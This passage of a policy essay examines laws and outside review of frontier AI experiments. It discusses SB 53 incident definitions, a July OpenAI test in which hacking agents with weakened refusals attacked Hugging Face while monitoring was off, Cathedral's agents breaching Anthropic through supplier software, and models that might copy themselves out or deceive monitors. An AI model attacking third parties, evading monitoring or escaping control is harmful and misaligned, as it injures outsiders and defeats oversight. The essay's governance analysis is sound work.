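California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, but doesn't require them to tell the public. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running in July. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think it is less clear whether the law excludes such tests.

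They explain that California, New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not an attack on a real company, so the exclusion for tests may not apply. The catastrophic risk requirement is harder to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

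Arnold and Llerena argue that this is backwards, because officials need the report to determine whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk. OpenAI did tell law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, according to a statement that KQED quotes from Bloomberg, so the gap in the law may not have kept the government from learning about it. The gap would matter more with a company that preferred to keep quiet. Even a mandatory report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

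SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries, generally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But a duty to summarise assessments is weak unless the law also sets minimum standards for them. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company whose reporting duties depend on a risk assessment has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. They also criticise some state laws for limiting how this information can be shared, for example with the federal government.

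The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a state can enforce what were voluntary promises. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covers an early dispute over a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI broke the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The first page of California's complaint over the Hugging Face attack cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not mention SB 53.

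In Europe, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A company must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation, which can happen before training ends. The code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, commits signatories to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit both the code and SB 53. Commission officials may therefore learn of a large model before the public does, but they cannot veto a test of it.

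The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release.

The June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to require licences. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government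 can evidently stop a release when it wants to, although no statute sets out how a company should apply or what standard it must meet. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says it wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Such tests could catch a dangerous product, but they would probably have missed the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

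## The case for and against outside review of AI experiments

As far as OpenAI's published account shows, nobody outside the company reviewed its July test before it began. That makes the test permissionless research, at least in practice. Which remedy would work depends partly on whether AI companies also skip outside review on principle, as some biohackers do. A company that mainly fears its rivals might welcome a rule that binds every company, while one that objects to asking permission would fight it.

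### Do AI companies share the norm?

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now sound far more cautious than Marc Andreessen. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for new laws and proposes mandatory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) lists a July statement by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among the earlier calls for shared rules.

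The companies' lobbying has been less consistent. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. A draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that the blogger Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei was arguing by the end of November that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law.

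A company can oppose a particular law without objecting in principle to needing permission. Its responses to different offers of review would show its reasons more clearly.

| Main reason for avoiding outside review | Review the company would accept | Review it would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Permissionless norm | None before the experiment | Even quick, confidential review that also binds rivals |
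| Competition | Review that binds every rival | Review that binds it alone |
| Secrecy | Reviewers who must keep quiet | Published reports |
| Scarce expertise | Anyone qualified | A committee of generalists |
| Distrust of government | Private reviewers | Officials |

Competition can discourage caution. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind, and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing towards the most capable AI it thinks it can control. But companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage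 of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei's explanation is that competition can also reward caution, because other companies copy a practice once job candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic.

The record is also consistent with companies keeping findings secret. Anthropic now lets six METR employees use its internal tools but can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI also controls what its outside assessors publish.

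Expertise is scarce enough that the companies are paying to create more of it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But scarce expertise can't explain the July test, because asking whether the monitors are on requires no rare skill.

The evidence of distrust of government is ambiguous. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute. Distrust, secrecy or pressure from Washington could each explain the decision. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland still wrote to a House of Commons committee in December that the company greatly valued its work with the institute (White, 2026).

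On this evidence, competition and secrecy explain the companies' policies better than the permissionless norm does. But leaders write little about routine decisions in their essays, and the July test looks like one. The best evidence would be internal records showing whether anyone suggested asking outsiders first, and how managers treated staff who wanted to delay a run. California's lawsuit may make some of these records public. A law requiring quick, confidential review at every company would also test this explanation, because a company that still fought it could not easily blame its rivals or the risk of leaks.

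### When a company goes first

Companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it. This resembles self-experimentation, and people can defend it on similar grounds. The company's engineers know the model best, and they encounter its faults before customers do.

The resemblance to self-experimentation is weak in who bears the risk. Forssmann's catheter could have killed only Forssmann, while OpenAI's July test harmed Hugging Face. Hugging Face and the people who stored private data there had no chance to refuse. Employees of AI companies are exposed too, and like a new recruit at Medicinalco, they may find it awkward to refuse a tool that everyone in the office uses. They may also not know what other teams are testing.

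Internal use of an AI model can produce better evidence than a self-experiment. Barry Marshall's experiment on himself could not show how other people would react to the bacterium, but employees can test the same model that customers will get, so thousands of sessions all provide evidence about it. The model may still behave differently in other circumstances. A reliable coding assistant may act very differently when someone asks it to break into software, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

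An AI experiment is harder to stop than a drug self-experiment, because software can copy itself and act on other computers. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face at once. If a model copied itself out of the company testing it, shutting down the original would not stop the copy. A drug stays in the body of the person who took it, and even Halford's live virus could have spread only through close contact. The recombinant DNA experiments that biologists paused in 1974 are therefore a closer comparison than a doctor who takes his own medicine.

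A model's faults could also reach later models, because companies use their models to build the next ones. White told the Commons committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Like spacing out the first doses of a new drug, the wait allows time for problems to appear before they can spread. It helps only if the fault appears within two weeks and somebody understands what it means. OpenAI missed its early warnings before the July attack.

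For low-risk work, though, the analogy with self-experimentation holds well. Someone who lets an agent reorganise the files on his own laptop bears the loss if it deletes them. He chose to run it, can see what it did, and can switch the computer off. No committee could inspect millions of laptops, and none should try. The same goes for a researcher who trains a small model to do arithmetic. This changes when the agent can affect other people, for example through a work email account, a payment card or the ability to attack other computers.

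A company can better decide which experiments to exempt from review by asking whether they would still be harmless if their isolation failed. Checking that the plan keeps an experiment away from outsiders isn't enough, because the July plan was meant to do that. Most everyday experiments would be exempt, but a test of a strong model's hacking ability with its refusals weakened would not.

### Did Cathedral have permission?

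In October, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, set AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic runs a bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report security holes under set rules. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how the agents got in through third-party software.

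The most detailed account of the dispute is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Washington Post*. Cathedral's agents reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic said the agents also reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to its suppliers' tools only when that failed.

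Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bug bounty rules, not disclosing everything it had done, and exaggerating the threat to national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's draft report for the *Post*, thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

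Stamos's view doesn't settle whether Cathedral had permission. A useful finding doesn't amount to consent after the fact, just as Richard Mancuso's improvement did not make Halford's herpes trial acceptable. A bug bounty also gives permission only for as long as the participant follows its rules. To find out whether Cathedral followed them, an outsider would need to compare the rules with Anthropic's access logs.

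Anthropic could give permission only for itself in any case. The vulnerable software belonged to a supplier, and the records concerned employees and business contacts who had presumably never heard of the programme. The supplier and these people were third parties in Cathedral's experiment, as Hugging Face was in OpenAI's. An important difference is that Anthropic could intervene. It says its monitors flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

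Uninvited testers have an advantage because they look in places a company has not thought to test. A bug bounty could keep much of that advantage if suppliers agreed to join it and its rules required testers to stop as soon as they reached personal records.

### The companies' reasons, and replies to them

OpenAI makes the most specific argument against relying on outside testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained it further to see whether a malicious person could give it what the company classes as High capability in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the computers and skills for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat it. OpenAI changed the final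 procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

This is a good reason not to make outsiders run every test, but it does not count against having them review plans beforehand. Ethics committees don't run drug trials either, but they can refuse a plan. OpenAI's reviewers had no such power and were examining records of completed test runs. The gpt-oss exercise suggests that outsiders could usefully have reviewed the plan before the first run.

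Delay is a serious objection to outside review of AI experiments. If a committee holds up a test for dangerous abilities for a month, people find out a month later which safeguards the model needs, and any employees already using the model are exposed to the unknown risk for that much longer. But the company could keep the model out of general internal use until the test is over, and then a slow committee would delay the company without exposing more people. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's September pause show that companies can accept such delays when they think the reason is good enough.

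Companies also worry about leaks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Cathedral's intrusion through a supplier's software partly supports this worry, because every additional organisation with access is another possible way in. Reviewers can work under confidentiality agreements on the company's own machines, which reduces the risk but also limits what the public learns. When the Commons committee asked about the blacked-out parts of METR's report on Anthropic, White refused to supply them because they could help other developers move faster, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

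OpenAI's outside assessors sign similar agreements. They may not publish results from an unreleased model without the company's written approval. OpenAI says it uses this approval to protect confidential information and check accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the result. Even so, a company that can approve or refuse a report has more influence over its reviewers than a drug company has over the FDA. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting the limits of what Anthropic publishes about itself: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

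A final objection is that review may become a formality, as it can when a drug company takes a rejected trial to another commercial board. Such a review can even do harm if it protects the company in court, as FDA clearance seems to have done for some device makers. Amodei wants to avoid this problem by keeping companies liable for harm even if they comply with AI safety laws. That would give a company a reason to take a reviewer's doubts seriously.

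### Limits that companies agree among themselves

If companies avoid caution because they fear falling behind, they could agree to slow down together. On 22 November Pachocki proposed a measure for such an agreement. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average, over many fragments, of

−ln(probability that the model gave to the correct fragment),

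and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Better prediction means a lower score.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a proposal for companies to promise not to go below an agreed loss score until they can monitor their models well enough. It reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki places the next leap in ability at 0.68 to 0.70. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI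 stands.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

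Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and welcomed work on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. A company with more repetitive code would get a lower loss from the same model. Loss also does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to The Rupture Brief, in Kaplan's figures OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

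An estimate from models with downloadable weights supports Kaplan's objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that ability rose about 52% as fast among models with the same perplexity as among the leading open models. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the big companies' models, but if it holds for them, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress.

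Checking is the more basic gap, although Kaplan's post does include evaluators inside the companies and independent testers. An outside body could also make scores comparable by keeping a secret set of code and measuring every company's model on it, but somebody independent would still have to judge the safeguards. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor what models do, but the July test showed that a company can have the monitoring tools and still run a dangerous test that nobody is watching.

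Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also doubts that American companies can do enough among themselves. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably needs an international agreement. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he does want the United States to seek coordination with China. This disagreement matters most for rules that slow a whole field, since a two-week committee review of one hacking test hardly affects the balance between the two countries.

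### Forms that outside review could take

Reviewers can look at a plan before an experiment starts, watch the work as it happens, or investigate what went wrong.

| Form | What it needs | What it would slow | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee that approves each plan, like an IRB | Members who understand AI security and can refuse | Every test it covers | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
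| Biosafety-style committee with risk levels | A way to rate a model before testing it | Tests at the higher levels | Dangerous models with too low a rating |
| Resident outside evaluators | Access like an employee's and freedom to report | Little, unless they can pause work | Events too fast or numerous for a small team |
| Independent investigation after incidents | Complete records and a right of entry | Only work that must wait for the findings | Unreported incidents |

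A committee modelled on an IRB would probably have asked about monitoring in July, but it could easily have missed the security holes. If OpenAI had written that its test environment was isolated from the internet, the members might have believed it, as OpenAI's own staff did. They could have asked for proof, and expertise would have helped them do so. An AI committee would also need a wider remit than an IRB, because it would exist mainly to protect third parties.

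A review committee would also have limited time. Suppose a company plans 2,000 tests a year and the committee has 4,000 hours. If it reviews everything, each plan gets two hours. If a simple rule exempts all but the 40 tests that could hurt outsiders, each of those gets 100 hours. The scheme then depends on the rule, and the company should not apply it unchecked, since it has an incentive to call tests routine.

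Risk levels would do this sorting systematically. Biologists have used them since soon after Asilomar, and tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025) explains that Anthropic modelled its own AI safety levels on them. But Anthropic sets its own levels, whereas many biologists had to follow outside rules to keep their government grants. AI companies have no such grants to lose, so a law would have to require them to follow outside levels.

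Rating a model is also harder than rating a germ, because the rating depends on the same tests that need review. Loss could help, since Kaplan says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The forecast seems better suited to triggering a review than to setting a fixed ceiling, because an error would then waste some hours or lead to a missed review, rather than block research across the industry. Later reinforcement learning could still make the model much stronger than its rating, so the company would have to update the rating during training.

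Resident evaluators are the form of outside review that companies have begun to try. In its earlier work for Anthropic, METR relied on what the company chose to supply. For a review of a 2025 risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. Evaluators with access like an employee's can follow decisions as people make them and question anyone they meet. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still demand redactions, so METR may have to publish a conclusion without some of the evidence for it.

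Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's arrangement with Anthropic is no real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges contrasts this with the rules for accountants, who could not audit people they had lived with or dated. Amodei had likened embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges is right about the current arrangement. Amodei's later proposal to put embedded evaluators into law could fix the lack of authority, but would not by itself make the evaluators independent. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Accenture is also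 an awkward choice as an independent evaluator, because it is investing a billion dollars in a partnership and has an interest in pleasing its partner.

Six people also can't watch everything. The July attack took two and a half days, but six evaluators spending ten minutes on each of the 1,300 transcripts METR received afterward would need about four and a half working days to read them. They would have to rely on automated monitors to stop an attack under way. They could do more good beforehand by checking that the monitors were on, if the company had to wait when they told it to.

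Independent investigation after an incident slows research least, because most experiments never cause one. The Titan inquiry shows how much investigators can establish when records survive. For this to work with AI companies, the companies would need a duty to keep logs, and investigators would need a right to examine a company's decisions as well as its models' behaviour. METR did not have that right in July. Investigation can't help the first victims, and it depends on someone noticing the harm. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers, but a smaller organisation without security staff might never have done so.
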